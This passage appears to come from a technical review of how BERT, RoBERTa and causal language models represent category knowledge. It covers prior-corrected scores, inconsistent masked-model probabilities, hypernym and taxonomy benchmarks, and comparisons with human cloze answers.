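A log ratio can mislead when both probabilities are tiny. If "nest" rises from one in a million with the subject hidden to one in ten thousand after "A robin is a", its log ratio is 4.61, higher than that of "bird", even though "nest" remains a very unlikely completion. This happens because the correction measures association, and "nest" is associated with robins. Setting a minimum probability or scoring only a closed list of categories excludes such words.

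Correcting for how common a word is can push down answers that are true but general. "Animal" is a correct answer for robins, but it is also a likely answer for many other subjects, so its prior may be high. If the answer key accepts every category above "robin" in WordNet, the correction can therefore lower a model's score. It suits studies looking for the most informative category, but it should not be a default.

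The prior also depends on the template. Kurita and colleagues found that many of their target words had low probabilities because the words made the template ungrammatical. They switched to a few common words such as "he", "she" and "flower" to get more reliable scores.

### Several words for one answer

A good answer can also score too low when the model divides probability between synonyms. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "computer" and "PC". If both are right, a worse answer with no synonym can score higher than either. Kauf and Ivanova warn that pseudo-log-likelihoods have this problem too, even after their correction.

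Holtzman and colleagues divide each option's probability given the question by its probability given only the general context of the task, which is close to what Kurita and colleagues do. If "PC" takes half the probability that "computer" would otherwise get in every context, both probabilities are halved and the ratio stays the same. Dividing doesn't fully cancel the loss if the share "PC" takes varies between contexts.

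*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that such competition cannot change the answer if all the words outside the list of options have less total probability than the gap between the top two options. If "bird" has 0.55, "fish" has 0.20 and everything else has 0.25, "bird" stays ahead even if every other word means "fish". This condition is almost never met in an ordinary open blank, where "bird" may have a probability of only 0.04. The paper also finds that moving more probability onto the options doesn't always improve accuracy, so competition can't be the whole explanation for wrong answers.

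Shani, Vreeken and Shahaf (2023), in *Towards Concept-Aware Large Language Models*, argue that the problem goes beyond synonyms. For "I can't get home for the holidays because of the ____", they count "snow", "blizzard" and "weather" as one idea. Their program paraphrases the sentence, collects the top 100 completions for each version, groups completions that have similar internal vectors in that sentence, and ranks the groups. This method treats "snow" and "blizzard" as alike when the topic is travel but can separate them in "I love eating ____ cones".

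Grouping words this way could hide the mistakes that a researcher testing categories is looking for. One example group contains "mom", "mother" and "dad". "Mom" and "mother" are synonyms, but "dad" is a co-hyponym, a different member of the same category. A program that grouped "bird" with "pigeon" would give the model credit for calling a robin a pigeon.

### Probabilities that do not fit together

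The pseudo-log-likelihood adds up log probabilities from several masked versions of a sentence. A masked model's probabilities for these versions need not all come from one joint distribution, which would give every possible sentence a single probability.

Take a text of two words, each of which can only be "yes" or "no", and suppose that a model has these probabilities:

- The first word is "yes" with probability 0.8 if the second is "yes", and 0.2 if the second is "no".
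- The second word is "yes" with probability 0.6 if the first is "yes", and 0.4 if the first is "no".

In the first line the odds on "yes" are 0.8/0.2 = 4 in one case and 0.2/0.8 = 1/4 in the other. Changing the second word changes the odds by a factor of 16, and this factor is the odds ratio. In the second line the odds are 1.5 and about 0.67, so the odds ratio is 2.25.

A joint distribution requires these two ratios to be equal. Let a, b, c and d be the probabilities of "yes yes", "yes no", "no yes" and "no no". The odds of a first "yes" are a/c if the second word is "yes" and b/d if it is "no", so their ratio is ad/bc. The odds of a second "yes" are a/b if the first word is "yes" and c/d if it is "no", so their ratio is also ad/bc. No joint distribution can therefore give 16 for one ratio and 2.25 for the other.

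Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, explain the conflict by counting. The joint distribution of the two words has only three free numbers, because the four probabilities must add up to 1, but the model supplied four. For a ten-token sentence with a realistic vocabulary, a masked model supplies almost ten times as many numbers as are needed to specify a joint distribution, even if only one token is masked at a time. A causal model supplies exactly as many as are needed, so its probabilities cannot conflict in this way.

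Having more probabilities than a joint distribution needs makes a conflict possible but not certain. *CONTESTS* (2024) points out that the probabilities would always agree if a model took them from counts of word sequences in one corpus. But in the networks that people use, they do conflict. Young and colleagues tested RoBERTa on 7,431 sets of four phrases, such as "Brown cats", "Brown dogs", "White cats" and "White dogs" at the start of the same sentence. Each set involves eight probabilities, and any seven of them determine the eighth if a joint distribution exists. For RoBERTa base, the calculated value and the model's own value differed by 0.836 on the log scale, a factor of about 2.3. For the large version, the difference was only slightly smaller, at 0.792. Young and colleagues call their way of choosing phrases "somewhat unprincipled", so the exact size of the gap could change with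 other phrases.

The interpretation of BERT changed along with this evidence. Wang and Cho had presented it as a Markov random field, which defines a joint distribution. Cho then published a post titled "BERT has a Mouth and must Speak, but it is not an MRF", which *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) cites. *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (2022) describes BERT as a dependency network, a collection of separately estimated conditional probabilities that may violate Bayes' rule.

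For a study of categories, the main consequence is that hiding the category and hiding the member are different tests. The probability of "bird" in "A robin is a ____" cannot be converted into the probability of "robin" in "A ____ is a bird". Scores corrected for prior probability also depend on the direction. In a joint distribution, "robin" raises the probability of "bird" by the same factor as "bird" raises that of "robin", but a masked model's scores may not match in this way. *What do Toothbrushes do in the Kitchen?* calculates its scores in both directions. Scores are easiest to compare when the blank is in the same place and the visible words are the same. If a study needs to compare across positions, it should report both directions.

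Multiplying the probabilities together, as the pseudo-log-likelihood in effect does, can give misleading scores even when the probabilities are consistent. Torroba Hennigen and Kim construct a two-word language in which "a a" has a probability of 0.97 and the other three combinations have 0.01 each. If the first word is "b", the second is equally likely to be "a" or "b", and vice versa. The product for "b b" is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25. For "a b" it is 1/2 × 1/98, or about 0.005, because "b" is rare after "a". The product is 49 times higher for "b b", although the two combinations are equally probable.

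They also show how to find the joint distribution closest to a model's conflicting probabilities. This reduced BERT base's perplexity on neighboring words in one set of sentences from about 75 to 22. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options that would leave a model equally uncertain.) But the method handles only two tokens at a time, and each example took more than 28,000 runs of the network.

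### Ranking whole statements

Wiland and colleagues' framework, BEAR, uses the repaired pseudo-log-likelihood to score full statements instead of predictions for a blank. It takes a subject and a list of possible answers, writes a statement for each answer, and counts the model as correct if the true statement scores highest. In their illustration, "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" scores −6.2, ahead of Bandar Seri Begawan at −7.1, Thimphu at −8.4 and Buenos Aires at −9.8. The answers can have any number of tokens, and the same test works for causal models, using their ordinary log-probabilities.

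The dataset has 7,731 facts covering 60 relations. Unlike in LAMA, each answer is correct equally often within a relation. RoBERTa large chose the right statement 21.5% of the time and BERT large 19.9%, compared with 4.7% for random guessing. The best causal model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, reached 66.9%, but it is more than 30 times as large as either. Among models of about 350 million parameters, RoBERTa large scored slightly higher than the causal ones.

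Wiland and colleagues found that adding up the scores of all the tokens in the statement worked better than using only the answer's tokens. If the scores were true probabilities, both methods would rank the answers identically, because the rest of the statement is the same for every answer. This sum, the pseudo-log-likelihood, also includes how well the answer predicts the subject, which may act as a kind of prior correction. Ending "A robin is a ____" with "bird" probably makes "robin" much more predictable, while ending it with "thing" does little.

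They also recommend adding the token scores rather than averaging them. The last piece of "souvenir" is almost certain once the earlier pieces are visible, so averaging gives the word an advantage over a one-token word such as "gift" without making it a better answer.

BEAR's results still depend on wording. For one relation about capitals, BERT base's accuracy fell by about 80% when the template changed from "The capital of [X] is [Y]" to "[Y] has its governmental seat in [X]". Wiland and colleagues also say that BEAR tests facts such as birthplaces and genres, not general properties of concepts. Its accuracy figures therefore don't measure category knowledge, but the method should carry over to statements such as "A robin is a bird" and "A robin is a fish", and each statement could use the correct article.

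Scores that rank statements well can still be poor measures of confidence. Kissling and colleagues applied softmax to BEAR scores and found that masked models were overconfident. For RoBERTa large, confidence and accuracy differed by about 44 percentage points on average. The gap fell to 14 points when they averaged over five wordings of each statement, counting a wording as zero if it led to a different answer. For ModernBERT large, a newer masked model, the gap fell from 40 points to 12. Averaging over wordings is worth the extra computation when reporting confidence.

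Lower accuracy doesn't explain the masked models' overconfidence. RoBERTa large and the causal GPT-2 large both get about 21% of the facts right. Kissling and colleagues compared them by Brier score, the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Even after averaging over wordings, RoBERTa scored 0.158 and GPT-2 scored 0.116. Kissling and colleagues believe the main cause is that masked models lack a true sentence probability.

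Double counting may be part of the reason. If "robin" predicts "bird" and "bird" predicts "robin", the pseudo-log-likelihood includes the same connection twice. This widens the gaps between statements' scores, and softmax turns wide gaps into probabilities near 0 or 1. Dividing every score by the same number would make the probabilities less extreme without changing the ranking, but the researcher would need facts with known answers to choose that number.

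## Tests against dictionaries and taxonomies

The simplest way to use completions as evidence is to choose the right answers beforehand and count how often the model gives them. Ettinger did this with 18 nouns and nine categories from a 1983 experiment on how people's brains respond to true and false sentences. For every noun, the right category was among the first five completions of both the smaller and the larger BERT. It came first for seven nouns (38.9%) in the smaller model and eight (44.4%) in the larger one. In every other case, the first completion repeated the subject of the sentence. BERT did far worse on the experiment's sentences containing "not".

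Ettinger concluded that BERT is "very strong at associating nouns with hypernyms". That is fair for the 18 familiar words tested, such as "robin", "daisy" and "hammer", but the results don't show how BERT handles less familiar ones.

### From 18 nouns to 576

Ravichander and colleagues built a larger set for the same nine categories, which includes "penknife", "bedbug" and "imaret" (a Turkish hostel for pilgrims). They kept only nouns with a single sense, which probably favored rare words, since common words tend to have several. On this set, the right category came first only 23.1% of the time and was in the top five 49.0% of the time.

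They ran the same test on simpler methods, which helps in judging these numbers:

| Method | First among all words | First among the nine categories |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, "A robin is a ____" | 23.1% | 67.5% |
| BERT, "robin ____" | 0.3% | 30.6% |
| word2vec | 3.5% | 60.6% |
| Always the most common category | – | 22.9% |

Word2vec is an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, based on the words that appear near it. It picks the category whose vector is closest to the noun's, without using a sentence. On the closed test, which has nine categories, it comes within 7 points of BERT, so most of BERT's success there could be due to association. On the open test, BERT is far ahead of word2vec, and it fails almost completely if the words "is a" are missing. BERT is therefore using the sentence rather than just listing words related to "robin".

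Ravichander and colleagues also sorted a sample of 50 answers that didn't match the key:

| Kind of answer | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No clear explanation | 34% | "horse" and "dog" for unrelated nouns |
| Very general word, often a part of speech | 30% | "An imaret is a noun" |
| True category outside the nine | 14% | "A bedbug is an animal" |
| Piece of the subject | 12% | "A penknife is a pen" |
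| Repetition of the subject | 10% | "A yacht is a yacht" |

"A penknife is a pen" seems to misapply a pattern in English compounds. Many contain their own category, as "steamboat" contains "boat", but the category is usually the last part, which here is "knife". "An imaret is a noun" classifies the word, as a dictionary entry would, instead of the building it names. BERT seems to give "horse" and "dog" as stock answers for words it has learned little about.

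BERT's first answer was true in 14% of the 50 sampled misses. If the same share holds for all the misses, its first answer was true for about 34% of the nouns, not 23%, though a sample this small gives only a rough estimate.

### Why some wordings score higher

Hanna and Mareček tested the smaller BERT on 863 words in 25 categories. The words come from the norms of Battig and Montague, which list what people wrote when asked to name members of a category. The table shows how often the expected category came first.

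| Prompt | All completions | Repetitions excluded |
|---|---|---|
| A robin is a ____ | 30.3% | 38.7% |
| A robin is a type of ____ | 16.2% | 31.4% |
| My favorite ____ is a robin | 35.7% | 35.7% |
| a ____, such as a robin | 48.3% | 50.3% |
| A handwritten sentence, then "A robin is a ____" | 42.5% | 44.8% |
| A robin is a ____. So is a hawk. | 51.7% | 57.4% |
| The same, with a program choosing the second word | 41.2% | 47.2% |

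The prompt "is a type of" does much worse than "is a", even though it specifies a category more clearly and can be followed by "animal" or "instrument". About half of the gap comes from repetitions. Hanna and Mareček suggest that the phrase is also less common in BERT's training text. Some of the wrong answers to this prompt are plainly associations. For the color mauve, BERT proposed "wine", "coffee" and "grape", which can be mauve but are not categories of color.

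Hearst's phrase "such as" rarely leads to repetitions, because hardly anyone would write "a robin, such as a robin". Excluding repetitions cuts its lead over "is a" from 18 points to about 12. The rest of the lead is probably because "such as" nearly always introduces an example of a category, while "is a" can begin any description, as in "A robin is a welcome sight".

Naming a second member helps with ambiguous words. "Orange" could be a fruit or a color, but next to "purple" it can only be a color. The 57.4% score is too generous, though, because Hanna and Mareček took the second word from the same category in the answer key. When a program picked the word with the most similar vector instead, the score was 47.2%, so more than half of the gain over the plain prompt depended on using the answer key. Hanna and Mareček admit that their handwritten sentences, one for each category, such as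 "An apple tastes good" for fruit, may also have contained clues. Sentences that a program found in a text collection gave no such clues, and with them the score fell to 33.6%, below the plain prompt's score.

They also compared BERT with specialized programs on a harder set of 1,500 words, many of them technical terms or names. It comes from SemEval, a series of competitions in which teams run their systems on the same data. All three of the prompts they tried beat the programs that had no training on labeled examples. With "such as", BERT even appeared to beat the best trained program on mean average precision, by 20.17 to 19.78. (This measure averages the precision at every cutoff from the first completion to the fifteenth.)

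That last result is doubtful. In every other row of the comparison, the mean reciprocal rank is higher than the mean average precision, but for "such as" the mean reciprocal rank is 12.65 and the mean average precision is 20.17. Precision over the first five completions is 10.49%, so BERT's later guesses would have to be far more accurate than its early ones to bring the average over fifteen cutoffs up to 20.17. The most likely explanation is that the two figures were swapped. If so, BERT's mean average precision was 12.65, still above the untrained programs but well below the best trained one.

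The SemEval set is still in use. *OntoTune* (2025) trains several versions of LLaMA 3 8B, a causal model, to find hypernyms, then compares them on four parts of the set. Their scores are not comparable to those of BERT completions made without such training, because the training teaches the models what kind of answer the key contains.

### True answers that count as wrong

With the "such as" prompt, BERT classified embezzlement as a "felony", which was marked wrong because the answer key listed "crime". Hanna and Mareček checked 100 of the supposed errors by hand and found that 35 were correct. They estimate that the prompt's true success rate was 66.4%, compared with the measured 48.3%.

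The same check put "My favorite ____ is" even higher, at 76%. But this prompt often produces answers like "thing", "subject" and "topic", which were its completions for medicine. On the SemEval set, its first completion was "word" for 305 of the 1,500 entries. With the "such as" prompt, "few" was among the top fifteen completions for 438 entries, presumably because people write "a few, such as Minneapolis". Scoring against a strict key penalizes "felony", and accepting every true answer rewards "thing", so neither method directly measures whether an answer is both true and informative.

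An answer key also can't show how often people would give its answers, which Cao and colleagues examined for six relations. A correct answer doesn't show where it came from either, because BERT gets the same score for answering "bird" whether it stored the phrase, associated two words or learned the relation.

Wrong answers are often more informative than right ones. BERT's first two completions for "An aircraft is a ____" were "glider" and "helicopter". Both are kinds of aircraft, so BERT reversed the category and its members, as we would expect if it had learned only that the words are associated.

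However, some right answers are hard to explain as stored phrases. Hanna and Mareček point out that BERT could produce "crime" after "My favorite", although few people write "My favorite crime is". They take this as a sign of some real learning, but still conclude that prompts like theirs cannot distinguish understanding from memory. The evidence supports their caution, since BERT could have learned the pair from other sentences.

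### Building hierarchies from completions

A taxonomy is a harder test than a list of pairs because the model has to place each term under the right one of many related terms, and putting a broader term under a narrower one breaks the hierarchy.

Jain and Espinosa Anke (2022), in *Distilling Hypernymy Relations from Language Models*, built taxonomies without any training. They took the terms of an existing taxonomy, put each one into "x is a type of ____", and let the model choose its parent from the other terms. They scored the links with F1, which combines precision P (the share of proposed links that are correct) and recall R (the share of correct links that the model found):

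F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best BERT model scored 23.0 on environmental terms, 37.9 on sciences, 24.9 on foods and 38.3 on equipment. It beat the winners of the original competitions on foods and equipment, where they had scored 17.3 and 27.6.

These scores look low partly because each blank holds only one token. Only 30% of the environmental terms have a single-token parent, so BERT's 23.0 is about three quarters of the highest possible score. For food, the limit is about 60%, and BERT scored less than half of that. However, the single-token rule also shortens the list of candidates, which makes the environmental result less impressive.

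The smaller RoBERTa scored 26.3 on equipment when it could choose any word in its vocabulary, but 0.0 when it had to choose from the list of terms. Removing wrong candidates shouldn't lower a model's score, so the 0.0 is suspect. The program likely looked up the terms without the space that RoBERTa attaches to a word in mid-sentence. The open-vocabulary scores are a better guide to the difference between the models, and there BERT led RoBERTa by only 1 to 6 points.

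Jain and Espinosa Anke also scored whole sentences, and the causal model GPT-2 did much better than BERT. On the equipment taxonomy, the larger version of GPT-2 scored 37.7 and the larger version of BERT scored 15.1. They used the original pseudo-log-likelihood, which inflates the scores of long words and may have lowered BERT's results.

Their ranking of prompts is the reverse of Hanna and Mareček's. "Is a type of" had an average F1 of 25.5, and "is a" only 7.4. They argue that "is a" is too ambiguous, and that among the clear prompts the more common ones work best. Their own numbers support the second claim only weakly. "Is the type of" appears 809 times in BERT's training text and scored 24.2, while "is a form of" appears 9,518 times and scored 22.1. Grammar may explain more of the difference between the rankings. Names of foods and sciences often take no article, and "is a" makes such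 answers unlikely, whereas Hanna and Mareček's categories are mostly countable things, like birds and tools.

### Training a model to build the tree

Chen, Lin and Klein (2020), in *Constructing Taxonomies from Pretrained Language Models*, trained the network for the task. They used 761 small pieces of the WordNet hierarchy, each with 10 to 50 terms, and kept 114 of them for the final test. Their method has two steps:

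1. Give the model a sentence such as "A dog is a mammal" for every pair of terms, and train it to judge whether the second term is the direct parent of the first.
2. Find the tree with the highest total score in which every term except the root has exactly one parent.

They counted all ancestors, not only parents. The larger RoBERTa reached an F1 of 63.5, compared with 12.4 for random trees. To see how much came from RoBERTa's original training, they repeated the experiment with random initial parameters. On the trees they used for this comparison, the score fell from 67.4 to 29.3. Most of the success therefore depends on what RoBERTa had learned from text, although even the network that started with random parameters learned something about what such trees look like from training on WordNet.

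The most common error, accounting for 38.8% of the wrong parent links, was skipping a level of the taxonomy. How much this lowers the score depends on whether the score counts only direct links or all ancestors. For example, WordNet puts botflies and horseflies under "gadfly", and gadflies under "fly", but the model put botflies and horseflies directly under "fly". If it also placed "gadfly" there, all three of its links are true, but only one is a direct link in WordNet. F1 is then 0.33 when counting direct links and 0.75 when counting ancestors, with a precision of 1 and a recall of 3/5.

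In other cases WordNet itself is questionable. The model put "good faith" under "sincerity", while WordNet puts it under "honesty". Chen and colleagues checked several dictionaries and could not decide which was right. WordNet also lists arteriography, which makes images of arteries, as a kind of arthrography, which makes images of joints. The model put the two side by side, which seems more sensible. Scores in nine other languages were lower, from 38.0 for Catalan to 58.7 for Chinese, but those answers were graded against the English hierarchy with translated words, which may not suit those languages.

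Definitions from the web raised the English score to 66.7. They helped when one term appeared in the other's definition and slightly lowered scores when it didn't, so part of the gain probably came from the model finding the answer in the text.

### How newer models compare

*BoostTaxo* (Ling, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods with newer ones on the same tests. The scores below are F1 over ancestors, for the WordNet pieces and for a set of science terms.

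| Method | Model | Trained on taxonomies? | WordNet | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a blank | BERT | No | 24.1 | 54.4 |
| Scoring sentences | GPT-2 | No | 41.6 | 39.5 |
| Judging pairs, then choosing a tree | RoBERTa | Yes | 66.7 | 41.2 |
| Chain-of-Layer | GPT-4 | No | 78.3 | 61.7 |
| Chain-of-Layer | GPT-4o | No | 66.0 | 28.0 |
| BoostTaxo | GPT-4o | No | 82.8 | 78.4 |

Chain-of-Layer gives a model all the terms at once and has it build the tree from the top down. BoostTaxo breaks the work into smaller steps. A small model, Qwen3-4B, judges each pair of terms using five wordings, including Hearst's "such as", and a second program adds terms with similar definitions. GPT-4o then ranks the remaining candidates and lowers the scores of parents that look too general. The last step chooses the best tree, as Chen and colleagues did.

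On WordNet, BERT's completions are far behind. On science terms, they beat the trained RoBERTa and one of the two GPT-4o systems. That GPT-4o system scored 28.0, mostly because of low recall: it left out most of the correct relations. The same GPT-4o scored 78.4 with a different procedure, so BERT's win is not evidence that it knows more about the sciences. All taxonomy scores, including BERT's low ones, depend on both the model and the procedure.

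GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the strongest models of 2026 would probably do even better. BoostTaxo also looks up definitions in Wikipedia, while BERT was given no definitions.

### Hiding the relation

A researcher can also show the model both terms and hide the words between them. Anelli, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Containment in MLMs*, gave BERT and RoBERTa prompts such as "Brooklyn Nets is ____ of sports team". They trained a small classifier to decide, from the probabilities of all the words that could fill the blank, whether the first term belongs to the second. The pairs came from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, and covered 783 classes and 8,753 individual things. In every false pair in the final test, the wrong class was related to the right one.

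The best combination reached an F1 of 88.1 and an accuracy of 85.1%. Judging from the published scores, about two thirds of the test pairs were true, so always answering "yes" would give an F1 of about 81 and an accuracy of about 67%. Accuracy is therefore the better guide here, and it shows a real but moderate gain.

It is harder to tell how much of that gain comes from the masked model. With fixed prompts, a reader that only added up weighted probabilities had F1 scores between 30 and 63, while a two-layer reader scored between 83 and 88. Anelli and colleagues think the two-layer reader picks up complex patterns in the predictions, but a more powerful reader can also learn more of the task by itself. They ruled out one simple form of memorization. When most of the individual things in the test were missing from the reader's training data, the two-layer reader's scores changed only slightly,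 from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 1.

The readers also did well at rejecting pairs in reversed order. This is some evidence that they recognize the direction of the relation, but names like "Brooklyn Nets" are easy to tell from classes like "sports team", so a reader could just learn that names don't belong in second place. Adding descriptions of the two terms usually lowered the scores, unlike in Chen and colleagues' experiment, where the model had trained on definitions.

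### Whether the answers fit together

Researchers can test a model's logical consistency without depending on a dictionary's choice of categories. Guerin and Chemla (2023), in *It is a Bird Therefore it is a Robin*, measured whether BERT treats the is-a relation as running in only one direction.

Lin and Ng (2022), in *Does BERT Know that the IS-A Relation Is Transitive?*, tested transitivity on 1,665 three-word chains from WordNet, such as humanoid, automaton, artifact, with an example sentence for each word. Each chain gave three true pairs, 4,995 in all, and they added the same number of false pairs. To label each pair, they joined BERT's internal vectors for the two words, found the most similar pair in a training set, and copied its label, so the test did not use completions.

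This method correctly classified 72.6% of all pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, and 65.2% of true pairs. Accuracy varied little with the number of steps between the two words, up to four steps. For the outer pair of a chain (humanoid and artifact), accuracy was 66.2% overall and 82.4% when the method had classified both inner links correctly.

Lin and Ng emphasize the shortfall from 100%, which means BERT's vectors don't fully respect transitivity. The rise from 66.2% to 82.4% has a simpler explanation than partial transitivity. The vector for "humanoid, artifact" shares its first half with "humanoid, automaton" and its second half with "automaton, artifact". If the vectors for those two pairs are near true examples, the vector for "humanoid, artifact" probably is too, without any inference from one link to the next.

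Later models have had trouble with similar chains. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested Mistral-7B, a small causal model, on the relation "proper subset", which holds between robins and birds. The model scored 0.79 on the rule that the relation runs only one way, but about 0.5 on transitivity, no better than guessing. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, repeats an example from 2022 in which the question-answering model Macaw answered that a sparrow is a bird and that birds have feet, but also that a sparrow does not have feet. Both models are weak by the standards of late 2026, so these failures may not carry over to the best current ones. But they show that a model can give individual dictionary facts correctly without drawing the conclusions that follow from them.

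## Comparisons with people filling in the same blanks

A model's score against a dictionary such as WordNet is hard to judge without knowing how people would score on the same questions, because people disagree with WordNet too. Cao and colleagues asked people to complete sentences such as "A professor is a part of a ____". For six of seven wordings, people answered "university", as did every model, but the WordNet-based answer key did not include it. The key lacked 12% of the words people gave, and for 3.8% of the prompts it contained none of their answers. A model that answered exactly as people do would therefore not get a perfect score.

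### One test for people and models

Cao and colleagues' study, first released in December 2024 and revised in 2025, covers six relations: a thing's categories (hypernyms), its kinds (hyponyms), the wholes it belongs to, its parts, its opposites and its synonyms. They put about 1,260 nouns into 40 templates to make 10,507 prompts. The blank always comes last so that causal models can fill it too. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and the causal model Llama-3, each in two sizes, and combined each model's results for "a" and "an", weighting them by how common each article is.

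The human answers came from 48 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small paid tasks. Four people saw each prompt, and each typed up to five nouns. Cao and colleagues pooled the answers and ranked the words by how often people gave them, so the "first answer" for people is the most popular answer in a group of four.

They compared people and models on five measures:

| Measure | How they calculated it |
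|---|---|
| Soundness | Precision at 1: how often the top word is in the key |
| Completeness | Recall at k: the share of the key's words among the top k |
| Symmetry | For opposites and synonyms, how often each word of a pair brings up the other |
| Prototypicality | How closely a model's list resembles people's, with half the score for the same top word and half for a similar list overall |
| Distinguishability | How far words in the right relation rank above words in some other relation |

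Distinguishability measures errors that are missed by checking only the top word. For "A wall is a part of a ____", the answer key has "building" and "house". One list might start with both, while another starts with "building", "arch", "partition", "house". Both lists have a valid word first, but the second ranks "arch", a part of a wall, and "partition", a kind of wall, above "house".

Six relations make 30 ordered pairs, such as wholes against parts, and each pair gets a score D between 0 and 1. Cao and colleagues count the pairs that score above a threshold p and average this count over all thresholds:

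AuDC = ∫₀¹ (number of pairs with D > p) dp

The area under the distinguishability curve (AuDC) is the sum of the scores for the 30 pairs, because a pair with a score of 0.7, for example, counts at every threshold below 0.7 and at none above it. People reached 21.3, a mean score of 0.71 per pair. The models reached between 7.5 (BERT-base) and 12.3 (Llama-3 70B), or 0.25 to 0.41 per pair. Cao and colleagues instead read the areas as the average number of pairs that people and models can tell apart. People scored above 0.5 on every pair.

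### How far behind the models were

People's first answers were valid 90% of the time for opposites and 54% to 75% of the time for the other relations. The best model reached 57% for opposites and about 30% for most other relations. On completeness, people scored between 38% and 50% for relations other than opposites, and no model reached 25%.

These figures average over all templates, including some that hardly anyone would write, such as "A wall belongs to constituents of a ____". The next table gives soundness, in percent, for each model's best template.

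| Relation | Example of a prompt | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | A robin is a kind of ____ | 34 | 47 | 42 | 46 |
| Kinds | A bird, such as a ____ | 29 | 39 | 30 | 31 |
| Wholes | A wall is a part of a ____ | 36 | 33 | 39 | 45 |
| Parts | Parts of a building include ____ | 22 | 33 | 8 | 19 |
| Opposites | A question is the opposite of ____ | 65 | 60 | 86 | 84 |
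| Synonyms | An answer is also called ____ | 14 | 27 | 55 | 65 |

Picking the best template after seeing the results slightly inflates the models' scores. Still, awkward wording seems to explain a good part of the gap, especially for Llama-3 on opposites and synonyms. The choice of template also affects how the models compare. Llama-3 leads on categories when all templates are counted, but RoBERTa-large matches it when each model uses its best template. The spread of scores differed between templates for every model on at least some relations, and Cao and colleagues found no clear sign of this in people.

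RoBERTa-large scored highest on naming kinds and parts even when all the templates were counted, with about 25% on each, although Llama-3 70B has nearly 200 times as many parameters. Cao and colleagues credit RoBERTa's training on context from both sides. They may be right, but the blank came last in every prompt, so RoBERTa had no words to the right of it during the test. Another possibility is that a causal model treats the blank as the middle of a longer sentence. After "An answer is similar to", the top three words included "in" for Llama-3 8B and "but" for Llama-3 70B. But this would lower Llama-3's scores on every relation, and it trailed only on kinds and parts. Cao and colleagues also cite the "reversal curse", the finding that causal models trained on "A is B" often cannot produce A when given B.

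The masked models tended to give opposites when asked for similar words. For "An answer is similar to a ____", people gave "response", "reply" and "solution", while both sizes of BERT and RoBERTa ranked "question" first. Cao and colleagues suggest that this is because opposites so often appear together in text, as in "day or night". A model that relies on association would be expected to make this kind of mistake. People made milder mistakes, tending to confuse synonyms with categories and kinds, which are close in meaning.

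### How good the human yardstick is

Some of the gap comes from the set-up. People knew that they had to give nouns. The models had only the unfinished sentence, so their lists include words like "yes" and "but". The answer key, however, puts people at a disadvantage because it contains only words that are single tokens for every model tested, so someone who called a lion a carnivore would get no credit.

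Four people per prompt is also very few. Together they gave about 8.5 words per prompt on average, and for 848 prompts all the answers were equally popular, so no word ranked first. Cao and colleagues left the kinds and parts of things out of the prototypicality measure because people seemed to have hardly any favorites in those two relations. That is hard to reconcile with studies in which people clearly rate some members of a category as better examples than others. The lack of favorites more likely comes from the small group size, because if four people name seven different birds, almost every bird gets one vote.

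On the remaining relations, the models' prototypicality scores were below 0.3, except for opposites, where most were around 0.4. It isn't clear how low these scores are, because a second group of four people would also disagree with the first. Scoring one group against the other would show how much agreement is possible.

*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) used much better human data, with at least 100 answers for each of 3,085 unfinished sentences. It compared these answers with predictions from the Pythia family of causal models. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a ____", people's top answers were "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp". The largest model tested, with 2.8 billion parameters, ranked "swarm" and "bee" highest, followed by word pieces that probably begin "hive" and "wasp".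 A smaller model ranked "new" third.

Larger models matched people better, but the best correlation between their probabilities and people's was only about 0.49. The models assigned an average probability of about 25% to words that three quarters of people gave. Small samples of people therefore can't fully explain why models and people disagree. However, these sentences test prediction in general rather than knowledge of categories.

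Even 100 answers give only a rough estimate of what people would say, since a word that one person in a thousand would give will usually not appear. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, addressed this by sampling as many words from GPT-2 for each blank as there were human answers. They were studying how well human answers and GPT-2 predict reading times, but the same step would make the six-relation study fairer. A researcher could draw four short lists from a model's ranking, instead of using the full ranking, and pool them in the same way as people's lists.

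### From properties to a concept, and back

People's answers can also supply the question. Weir, Poliak and Van Durme (2020), in *Probing Neural Language Models for Human Tacit Assumptions*, took a collection of properties that people had listed for everyday things and had BERT and RoBERTa name the thing. For each of 266 concepts they began with the property that the most people had mentioned and added one at a time, up to ten, which made 2,660 prompts. For "bear" the first prompt was "A ____ has fur", and RoBERTa-large's completions changed as the sentence grew:

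| Number of properties | What had been added | Top three completions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fur | dog, cat, fox |
| 3 | Large size and claws | cat, bear, lion |
| 8 | Teeth, being an animal, eating, a brown color and a home in the woods | bear, wolf, cat |

RoBERTa-large's mean reciprocal rank rose from 0.23 with one property to about 0.85 with ten, while the weakest model reached about 0.5 with ten. Size and training recipe both seem to matter, since RoBERTa-large did better with four properties than any other model did with ten, and RoBERTa-base and BERT-large performed about equally well.

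A mean reciprocal rank of 0.85 is a strong result, because it means the right word came first for at least 70% of the concepts. If the right word ranks first for a share f of the concepts and second for the rest, the mean is f + (1 − f)/2, which equals 0.85 when f is 0.7. Since the right word ranks lower than second for some concepts, f must be higher to give the same mean. A model could score 0.5 without ever ranking the right word first, by always ranking it second.

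A perfect score was impossible because the ten properties of a buffalo fit a cow equally well. Given those properties, which included eating grass, living in herds and having four legs, RoBERTa-large's first answer was "cow" and BERT-large's was "man".

Visual properties such as "has fur" helped less than facts about what a thing does or where it lives. Weir and colleagues found that the average visual property belongs to about six concepts in the collection and the average non-visual one to about three. This may partly explain the difference, since visual clues narrow the choice less for people and models alike. They also note that earlier work points to the models' lack of visual input as a cause.

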